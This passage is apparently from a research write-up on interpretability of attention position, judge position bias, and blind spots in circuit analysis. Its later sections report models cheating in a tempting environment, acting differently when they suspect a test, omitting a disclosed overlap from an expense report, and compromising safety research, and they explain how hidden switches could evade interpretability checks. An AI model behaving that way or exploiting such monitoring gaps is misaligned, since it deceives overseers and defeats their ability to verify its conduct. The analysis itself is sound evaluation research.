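Slow pairs still change the score with distance, only more gradually, so Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object to reading low frequencies as non-positional. In the table above, the slow pair falls to 0.54 at a distance of 10,000 tokens. In a long document, a head that relies on slow pairs could miss a matching token just because it is far away.

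### Measuring whether a head follows position or content

Frequencies are indirect evidence about what a head does. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the behaviour directly. A head acts positionally on an input if shuffling the earlier tokens' vectors leaves the score at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if each vector keeps its score wherever it moves.

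They prove that a head cannot do both unless its attention is uniform. Let P be the mean squared change in a position's score when the vectors are shuffled, and S the mean squared change in a vector's score when it moves. Then

variance of the scores ≤ P + S

If P and S are both zero, all the scores must be equal.

For real models, Urrutia and colleagues divide the prompt into blocks, swap two blocks, and compare the average attention on the two places before and after. Suppose a head gives 0.09 to the first place and 0.01 to the second. If these values don't change after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. If they become 0.01 and 0.09, the positional score is 0.22 and the symbolic score is 1. The lower score isn't zero because both are cosine similarities. A head that gives both places 0.05 in both runs scores 1 on both measures, so the two scores should always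 be reported together.

Early heads in Gemma 2 2B were mostly positional and late heads mostly symbolic on prompts that paired 256 names with favourite colours and then asked for one person's colour. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question concerned the first name, and positional behaviour gradually took over as the queried name moved towards the end of the list. The term "positional head" therefore describes how a head behaves on a certain kind of input.

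Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, in line with the results for Gemma 7B. But many of the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means nearly uniform attention, whereas Barbero and colleagues found that positional heads rely on those pairs. Averaging over blocks of several tokens may explain the difference, because it can erase most of the pattern of the fastest pair, which completes a turn about every six tokens.

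Urrutia and colleagues also designed two tasks to separate positional from symbolic ability. In the first, the last token gives a position and the model must return the symbol there. In the second, the last token gives a symbol and the model must return the number attached to it. They prove that a one-layer model with a symbolic head can't solve the first task, and that a simple positional head can't solve the second. One-layer models trained with a single frequency failed the first task when the frequency was too low and the second when it was too high.

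When the frequency was too low, accuracy on the first task was worst for answers in the middle of the prompt. Large language models often show a similar dip, known as "lost in the middle", but nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Many heads attend mostly to the token a fixed number of places back, which appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for these heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 500 long prompts. They counted a head if an average of at least 10% of its attention went to one distance, and they studied distances from 0 to 4.

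Next, Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens. The diagonals remained, and for most heads the attention on the diagonal was more than half of its original value. This is a good test of whether a head needs meaningful text. They conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, which goes too far, because the test also left the trained weights unchanged.

In these heads, the queries or the keys point in almost the same direction at every token before rotation. The height and starting point of each cosine then barely depend on the words, and the score is approximately

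Σ A_l cos(θ_l r + φ_l), with l running over the pairs

where A_l and φ_l are constants. To see which frequencies mattered, the researchers left six pairs at a time unrotated. Doing this to fast pairs weakened the diagonals most, medium ones had a milder effect, and slow ones had the least.

The 10% threshold is low enough to include heads that direct most of their attention elsewhere. The researchers also excluded attention to the first four positions, where sinks usually form. A head on their list could therefore attend mostly to the start token much of the time, but that wouldn't establish whether the head is idle at those times.

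### What training data and the positional scheme determine

A pair with angle θ can rank distances without ambiguity only up to π/θ, where its cosine stops falling. Among the frequencies that cover all distances up to W, the fastest separates them best. Wu and colleagues prove that the best frequency is therefore

θ = π / W

If the relevant information lies within 32 tokens, this gives about 0.1 radians per token, and for 2,048 tokens about 0.0015.

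They tested this on two-layer attention-only models, with sequences made of blocks whose tokens share one hidden value plus noise. The task was always to retrieve the token 16 places back, but as the block length B rose from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency fell roughly as 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. An analyst therefore can't infer how far away a head attends from its typical frequency alone, because the frequency also reflects how far related information spreads in the training data.

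In Qwen2.5-1.5B, use of the rotary frequencies was nearly even before training and concentrated on the low-frequency pairs afterwards. It was much the same on general instructions and mathematics problems, so an analyst can measure it once and expect it to hold for similar text.

The positional scheme influences how a model solves a problem, but it may not determine the solution. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared previous-token heads in seven models by how strongly the product of their query and key matrices rotates vectors. In the three RoPE models, the five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank between the 79th and 89th percentile of all heads on this measure. In the three models with learned positions and the one with ALiBi, the median rank was between the 14th and 26th percentile. An analyst who learned to recognize positional heads from the weights of a RoPE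 model would miss them in GPT-2.

Li also tested the rotation causally. The cosine for a previous-token head splits into two parts:

cos(θ(r − 1)) = cos θ cos(θr) + sin θ sin(θr)

For θ = 1, removing the sine part leaves 0.54 cos(r), which peaks at r = 0, so this pair would now favour the current token. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated text, where induction heads depend on a previous-token head earlier in the model. In each RoPE model, the largest effect came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

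| Model | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

At least 92% of the other heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Even the other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several of them have the same function.

The finished RoPE models depend on the sine part, but a model can learn induction another way. When Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that pushed the sine part to zero, they still learned induction, though it took about 1.4 times as long. The new previous-token head still favoured a distance of one.

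### How circuit discovery loses position

Automatic circuit discovery usually gives each connection in the model one score, added up over all the tokens in a prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that result. This made-up example has three connections and four token positions:

| Connection | Scores by position | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
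|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, −95, 0, 0 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| B | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| C | 60, 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Connection A has the largest effect at any single position but ranks last when effects are summed across positions, because its two effects cancel. B ranks above C because it has a modest effect at every position, although C's effect is twice as large at the one position where it acts. Summing absolute values corrects A's ranking but still wrongly places B above C.

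Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Preventing scores at different positions from cancelling changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Ranking connections by their largest value at any position, rather than by their absolute sum across positions, changed 17.5%. Using the same ranking method on different samples of data changed less than 4%.

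Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each connection separately at each position, including connections that carry information between tokens. It replaces one key, value or query with its counterpart from a contrasting prompt, recomputes the attention head's output, and then estimates the effect of the change in that output using the gradient, as in attribution patching. The method computes the head's softmax exactly but approximates everything after the head linearly.

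Prompts of different lengths need one more step, because the fifth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in another. The researchers divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", add up the scores within each span, and average over prompts. A language model can draft and apply the labels. It did better when also given a list of the tokens that the studied model's answer was most sensitive to.

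In tests on two tasks in GPT-2 Small and two in Llama 3 8B, the position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer connections than ordinary circuits. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one, they needed orders of magnitude fewer for similar accuracy. Part of this reduction comes from how size is counted, since a connection in an ordinary circuit has to be present at every position. But removing a connection from positions where it does nothing also makes the explanation more precise.

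Spans reduce the original problem but don't remove it, because effects of opposite sign can still cancel within one span. In the year task, labeling all four digits of the start year as one span gave worse small circuits than separating the first two digits from the last two. All prompts must also have the same spans in the same order, so two word orders can't be compared within a single circuit.

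A position-aware circuit identifies the tokens at which a component matters, but not whether a head attends to those tokens because of their position or their content. Separating the two still requires the controls below.

### Controls for position

Suppose a head attends from the end of a prompt to an item earlier in it. Three changes to the prompt give different results depending on the reason:

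| Change to the prompt | Head follows content | Head attends at a fixed distance | Head attends to a fixed place from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add neutral text before everything except the start token | Same item | Same item | Different token |
| Pad: add neutral text between the item and the end | Same item | Different token | Same item |
| Swap the item with an equivalent one of equal length | Follows the item | Stays at the place | Stays at the place |

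Shifting a prompt by putting neutral text before it also moves the prompt further from the start token, which many heads use as a sink, and gives the heads new tokens to attend to. Comparing several neutral texts of the same length helps separate these effects from the effect of position. In GPT-2, an analyst can instead change the position numbers and leave the text alone, which isolates the effect of the learned position vectors. In a RoPE model, adding the same amount to every position number doesn't change the output, because attention depends only on the differences between positions. The same change is therefore useful there only as a check on the code.

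Padding has to be long enough for the frequencies involved. Ten extra tokens rotate the fastest pair by more than one and a half circles, but the slow pair in our example by only 0.001 radians. A null result with short padding therefore doesn't rule out a positional effect that depends on slowly rotating pairs. Long runs of one repeated token make poor padding because they can create extra attention sinks.

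Changing the input length can also separate explanations that predict the same attention pattern at the original length. Wu and colleagues trained a model on lists of eight pairs followed by a question whose answer was always in the fifth pair. The model could have learned to attend to the middle of the list or to a fixed distance from the end. With 16 pairs, it attended at the same distance from the end, so the second explanation was correct. When they halved all the RoPE frequencies, a common way to extend a model to longer texts, the attention moved to the middle. Researchers should therefore repeat position tests after any such extension.

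Swapping two items cannot classify a head with uniform attention, since its pattern looks the same whether it depends on position or content. Swapping also changes the vectors of both items, even though their words stay the same, because the later item can attend to the earlier one but not the reverse. If two answers trade places but the labels "A" and "B" stay where they are, a head that attends to the letter "A" appears positional. Swapping the labels and the order separately avoids this.

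The fourth control changes position and content inside one head. In a RoPE model, the analyst records the queries and keys before rotation in two runs, then recalculates the score with the vectors from one run and the distance from the other. Take a single pair with θ = 1 and φ = 0. In the first run |q| |k| is 2 and the distance is 1, and in the second they are 10 and 2:

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
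|---|---|---|
| Vectors from run 1 | 1.08 | −0.83 |
| Vectors from run 2 | 5.40 | −4.16 |

Changing only the content raises the score by 4.32, and changing only the distance lowers it by 1.91. These effects sum to a rise of 2.41, but changing both lowers the score by 5.24. Distance and content multiply each other, so a paper should report the score for all four combinations rather than a single "share due to position". The analyst also has to recompute the softmax, because each attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores.

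This patch treats everything in the unrotated vectors as content, though earlier layers may have written positional information into them. In GPT-2, the equivalent patch fully separates position from content only at the embedding, where the position vector is a separate term. Later layers mix that vector with information about the words, and normalization rescales the mixture.

### Position bias in model judgements

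Developers often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers, and the choice can depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs and showed every pair in both orders. When a judge had to pick a winner, it chose the same position both times, and therefore different answers, in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

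The rate alone doesn't prove a bias towards either place, because a judge that picked at random would choose the same place twice in half of all pairs. The direction is more informative. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three judges chose the same place in both orders when comparing summaries:

| Judge | First place both times | Second place both times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
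| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

Guessing can't explain the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o-mini. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. It can also occur when a judge scores a single answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges scoring one text against a rubric favoured certain positions in the list of scores. It recommends rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

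These studies measure the bias without examining the models' internals. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, intervened on the activations of 41 open models acting as judges. Removing the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. This is good causal evidence that a limited set of heads carries much of the bias. Other heads or the MLPs could account for the large part that remained.

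Attribution would have been a poor guide to the components that matter. In the same experiments, the ranking from a common attribution method correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of interventions, and 82% of the influence on the verdict was indirect.

The usual way to correct for position bias is to average over both orders of the answers. Across eight benchmarks, this raised 50 judges' agreement with human labels from 0.577 to 0.625. But on a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, it lowered agreement from 0.483 to 0.456. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had been partly masking a bias towards longer answers.

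Removing the heads shows that they matter, but not what they respond to. They might attend at a certain distance, attend to a label such as "Answer A", or read a signal that an earlier layer wrote when the second answer began. Swapping the labels and the answers separately, and adding padding between the answers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

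## Judging which safety-relevant behaviours could be missed

Developers use models to grade and monitor other models, so a judge model that favours an answer because of its position is a safety problem. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of that bias to particular heads. For other behaviours that a safety assessment must cover, the evidence linking them to normalization, sinks or position is often weaker, and sometimes absent.

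| Behaviour | Part of the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of confidence | Final normalization denominator | Causal, from freezing tests and from models without normalization |
| Choosing an answer by its place | Attention heads, with the role of positional encoding unclear | Partial, from removing heads |
| Following instructions | Position, massive activations | Slight |
| Refusal, deception, recognition of tests | Norms, sinks, denominators | Conjecture |

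### The evidence for each behaviour

In experiments that measured next-token probabilities, freezing the final denominator removed most of the effect of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons, so confidence in this sense can depend on that denominator. But a chat model also expresses confidence by choosing between words such as "certainly" and "probably", and changing the final denominator barely changes how the model ranks candidate words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, and these may have nothing to do with entropy neurons.

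Changes in the final normalization denominator could matter more for rare outputs. Suppose a harmful action starts with a token whose logit is 10 below that of the top token, and no other token comes close to the top one. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model picks the harmful token about 4.5 times in 100,000. If the denominator rises by 10%, the gap shrinks to 9.1 and the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. A test that always takes the most likely token could not detect this shift. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, sampled Opus 5 at temperature 1, so its tests could in principle detect it.

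The evidence on position goes no further than experiments that remove attention heads from judge models. There is even less evidence for instructions, and no causal test appears to separate the effect of an instruction's place in the prompt from the effect of its wording.

Weak evidence suggests that massive activations affect instruction-following. Shi and colleagues masked some of the channels that attention reads, starting at the layer where these activations emerge. They chose channels with a large learned scale in RMSNorm, and report gains in instruction-following and mathematics. On five question-answering benchmarks, the mask raised the scores of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by 0.1 to 0.9 points without further training. Gains of that size show that the channels have some influence on performance, but not that they carry instructions.

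The last row of the table is conjecture. No published study appears to have compared refusal, deception or recognition of tests with the denominators free and with them frozen, or measured these behaviours after swapping the norms between runs. Sinks have received a little more attention. Shi and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 that discuss them in connection with safety mechanisms.

### Why frozen quantities weaken claims of absence

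Circuit analyses could miss these behaviours for the same reason they can miss entropy neurons, because they give little or no credit to a component that acts through a frozen quantity.

*Circuit Tracing* contains a probable example. The model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph holds fixed. Anyone who took the graph as complete would conclude that "National" hardly matters.

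This problem is less serious for claims that a component contributes to a behaviour. If a researcher changes a component in the original model, with nothing frozen, and the behaviour changes, then the component matters, whatever else the analysis left out. A claim that a circuit is complete, or that a model has no mechanism for some behaviour, applies only to what the method could have found.

### How much information each part could carry

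The argument against worrying is that most of these quantities are too few or too constant to do much. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and 4,096 channels, which gives the following counts for each token:

| Quantity | Numbers per token | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | 4,096 | – |
| Denominators at all normalization steps | 65 | Neighbouring values are similar |
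| Shares of attention on the sink | 1,024 | Many heads may stay near one value |
| Position | 1 | The analyst already knows it |

For a rough upper limit on one denominator, treat it as a noisy signal. If the useful variation has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation n, and both are roughly Gaussian, the denominator can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits

When s is ten times n, this is 3.3 bits. A residual vector with the same ratio in 4,096 independent channels could carry about 13,600 bits. The model computes the denominator from the residual stream, so the full vector already contains any information in the denominator.

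A component also needs a large output to signal through the denominator. To make everything else in the stream 3% weaker after normalization, it has to add a perpendicular vector about 25% as long as the stream, since √(1.03² − 1) ≈ 0.25. An output of that size stands out in a list of component norms. A perpendicular output 10% as long as the stream weakens everything else by only 0.5%. But many small outputs could add up to a larger effect, so checking components one at a time can't rule out this kind of signalling.

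A massive activation at a fixed start token can't contain any evidence that the rest of the prompt is a test. The causal mask prevents the token from attending to anything after it, so its vector at a given layer is the same in every text. Qwen3-4B has no fixed start token, so its first token changes from text to text, but Shi and colleagues found that this token's vector points in nearly the same direction across inputs once the massive activation has formed.

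RMSNorm also removes most of the remaining variation in size. In the earlier example, a token has two channels at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1, and RMSNorm turns each spike into 45.21. If both spikes were 5.5% larger, the relative standard deviation that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B, the next layer would still receive 45.21. Only the token's other channels would change noticeably, and they were already tiny.

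This reasoning is weaker for spike tokens later in a text, because these can attend to earlier tokens. A model could in principle store information in which full stop or line break spikes. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen-2.5-7B the value along the main direction also depends on the text, so the claim that it is nearly constant has to be checked for each model.

Attention sinks could carry the most information. Even with only two distinguishable levels of sink attention per head, 1,024 heads could carry up to 1,024 bits per token. A method that freezes attention could therefore miss far more information than one that freezes only normalization denominators.

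The removal experiments give some reason not to worry, since GPT-2 predicts text almost as well with constant normalization denominators. But they are weak evidence about refusal, because GPT-2 is not a chat model and was never trained to refuse.

### How a small signal can switch a behaviour

A normalization denominator could not do the computation needed to write a convincing lie, but it could hold the one bit needed to signal whether to lie. That small signal could switch on a behaviour that ordinary attention heads and MLPs carry out.

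A denominator could do this if some direction in the stream keeps a steady value b. After normalization, the next layer receives b/S in that direction, where S is the denominator. Suppose b = 10 and a neuron activates when this input exceeds 4.5. The neuron is on when S = 2, because the input is 5, but raising S to 2.5 lowers the input to 4 and turns it off. If an analyst freezes S at 2, the neuron stays on, and the component that raised S appears to have no effect on it.

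In practice such a switch would be fragile. Raising S from 2 to 2.5 requires a perpendicular output 75% as long as the residual stream. A 3% rise would need a smaller output, but it moves the reading only from 5 to 4.85, so the neuron's threshold would have to fall between those two values. Norms varied by about 3% between similar prompts in Guda's measurements, so the noise would be as large as the signal. The formula above then gives half a bit, too little for a reliable yes or no at one token.

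An attention sink makes a better switch, because when a head attends less to the sink, what it writes from other tokens can multiply. It is unknown whether any sink controls a safety-relevant behaviour.

A small addition to a model's input can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't show which part of the network carried the signal, though ordinary processing of the added words is the obvious candidate.

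Before a model can behave differently in a test, its attention and MLP layers have to extract the evidence of a test from the text and write something about it to the residual stream, where probes and similar tools can look for it. If the model then switches its behaviour through an attention sink or a normalization denominator, an analysis that leaves these out would miss how the representation affects the behaviour. The greater danger is therefore that an analyst finds the representation and wrongly concludes that it has no influence.

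### Interpretability in Anthropic's 2026 assessments

Anthropic has used these methods in recent safety assessments. Its February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) used attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its July assessment of Opus 5 relied on a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

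Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second, truncated copy tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. Both copies first learn from text summaries written by another Claude model, which already lets them explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80%.

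An NLA reads activations from a normal run, so it doesn't freeze attention or denominators. But it covers one layer, in the middle or later part of the model, and it first scales every activation to length 1, which removes the norm. If the norm at that layer mattered for a later decision, the NLA's text could not contain that information, though it could reflect effects that norms in earlier layers had already had on the vector's direction.

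Scaling to length 1 also helps because a few tokens with enormous activations can't then dominate the variance score, as they do for SAEs trained on raw activations. But a good score doesn't guarantee that the text mentions every small signal. A component one-tenth as long as the vector makes up only 1% of its squared length, so a tool that already misses 20–40% of the variance could omit it with hardly any penalty.

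| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Recorded attention weights and denominators can stay fixed |
| SAE features | Nothing important is in the reconstruction error |
| NLA texts | The vector's direction at one layer is enough |
| Steering | The added vector's direction, rather than its size, causes the change |

NLA texts can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes invent details, such as a named king in a passage about a dynasty, while getting the theme right. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. To test whether the texts describe something the model uses, the researchers took a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit" and rewrote the NLA text to be about a mouse. They converted both texts back into activations and added the difference Δ to the stream:

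h becomes h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The steering strength here is a fraction α of the local norm. When the steering was strong enough, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is causal evidence, but it leaves open what else contributes to the plan.

For Opus 5, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator use an NLA to look for conflicts between the model's internal states and its visible reasoning. Other monitors had flagged the transcripts, most of which came from an early snapshot of the model. In one, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA texts at those tokens mentioned a lenient grader, although the prompt contained no grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

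This is a useful lead, but the card's section on model internals describes no intervention on the supposed grader representation. The readout and the omission occurred together, but the NLA doesn't establish that one caused the other. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic makes a similar claim about what is present in the model, reporting interpretability evidence that it is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

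The same gap appears in measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored the findings of an investigator with interpretability tools. A score of at least 6 out of 10 means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The judge gave such a score to 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

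A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic inhibited Opus 4.6's representations of evaluation awareness, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspicion may be part of how it recognizes misuse. The steering also reduced spoken awareness more than unspoken awareness. Much of the awareness may therefore have remained, so the limited effects on other tests are weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter there.

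Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the largest claim that a problem is absent, judging unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". This claim rests on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and an examination of the training that these models actually received. A blind spot in the interpretability tools would weaken only the alignment assessment. The report lists two relevant limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find. The second limitation would apply to misalignment produced by a hidden switch.

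### Accepting a claim that a behaviour has been located

An evaluator can ask for the evidence in this order, and stop when an answer is missing:

1. A measure that can register the claimed effect. For confidence this means probabilities or entropy, and for a rare action it means the rate at a stated sampling temperature.
2. An intervention on the component in the original model with nothing frozen, next to interventions on random components or directions of the same size. Without this, the claim is only a correlation.
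3. The same intervention with the denominators frozen, and then with attention frozen as well.
4. The reverse experiment, which puts the component's activity into a run where the behaviour is absent and checks whether the behaviour appears.
5. A repeat on prompts with different wording, order and length.

Suppose that ablating a component lowers the probability of refusal by 0.40 when nothing is frozen, by 0.38 when the normalization denominators are frozen, and by 0.10 when attention is frozen too. The denominators make little difference, but freezing attention removes about three-quarters of the remaining effect. An ordinary attribution graph, which holds attention fixed, would therefore explain only a small part of what the component does. The evaluator can accept that the component contributes to refusal but should reject a circuit that leaves out the attention step.

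If the second item succeeds and the fourth fails, the component may be necessary for the behaviour without determining whether it occurs. For example, removing a head that supplies a constant can break many behaviours, but putting it back won't create any of them.

Evidence from outside the network can be more conclusive than another readout from inside it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA texts suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one prompt, which ruled out the most obvious trigger. Following the clue from the NLA texts, they found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

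### Accepting a claim that a behaviour is absent

A claim that a behaviour is absent needs stronger evidence than a claim that it is present, because a method can fail to find something for many reasons. The evaluator should first check that the claim goes no further than what the experiment tested. Results from an early snapshot may not apply to the released model, and results from one layer don't cover the others.

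The next step is a positive control, a model known to have the mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an intentionally misaligned model, and agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. This is good evidence that the method can detect that type of misalignment, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a switch built into an attention sink or a normalization denominator. To test that, researchers would have to train a small model whose behaviour changes through one of those channels, then check whether the tool finds the switch.

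The frozen quantities also need a test. A researcher can run two prompts of equal length, one with a line announcing a benchmark and the other with a neutral line in its place, then copy the normalization denominators from the first run into the second while leaving everything else free to change. A separate run can do the same with each head's share of attention on the sink, rescaling the head's other attention weights so that the total remains one. If the behaviour doesn't change in either case, neither set of quantities is enough on its own to switch the behaviour on those prompts. Another run that copies both sets together is also worthwhile, because several weak signals may work together.

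The evaluator should also ask for the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 actively continued to compromise safety research in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples are independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. Even if there had been no such cases, the true rate could still have been 0.2%. White-box methods need a similar figure, such as the weakest planted signal the method reliably finds.

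What a model says is a poor guide to whether it recognises an evaluation. In the institute's main test, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 9.8% of runs, but when asked directly, it could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies 95% of the time. The institute also notes that models may be able to act on such recognition without saying so, so a model that doesn't mention an evaluation may still have recognised it.

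A claim that a model lacks a mechanism is acceptable if it includes the limits of the search, as in "On 2,000 matched prompts, with attention patterns and normalization denominators free to change, we found no component whose removal changed the refusal rate by more than 2 percentage points, and the same search found the mechanism we had planted in a control model." No current method can supply the evidence needed to claim that "the model has no hidden mechanism for refusing".
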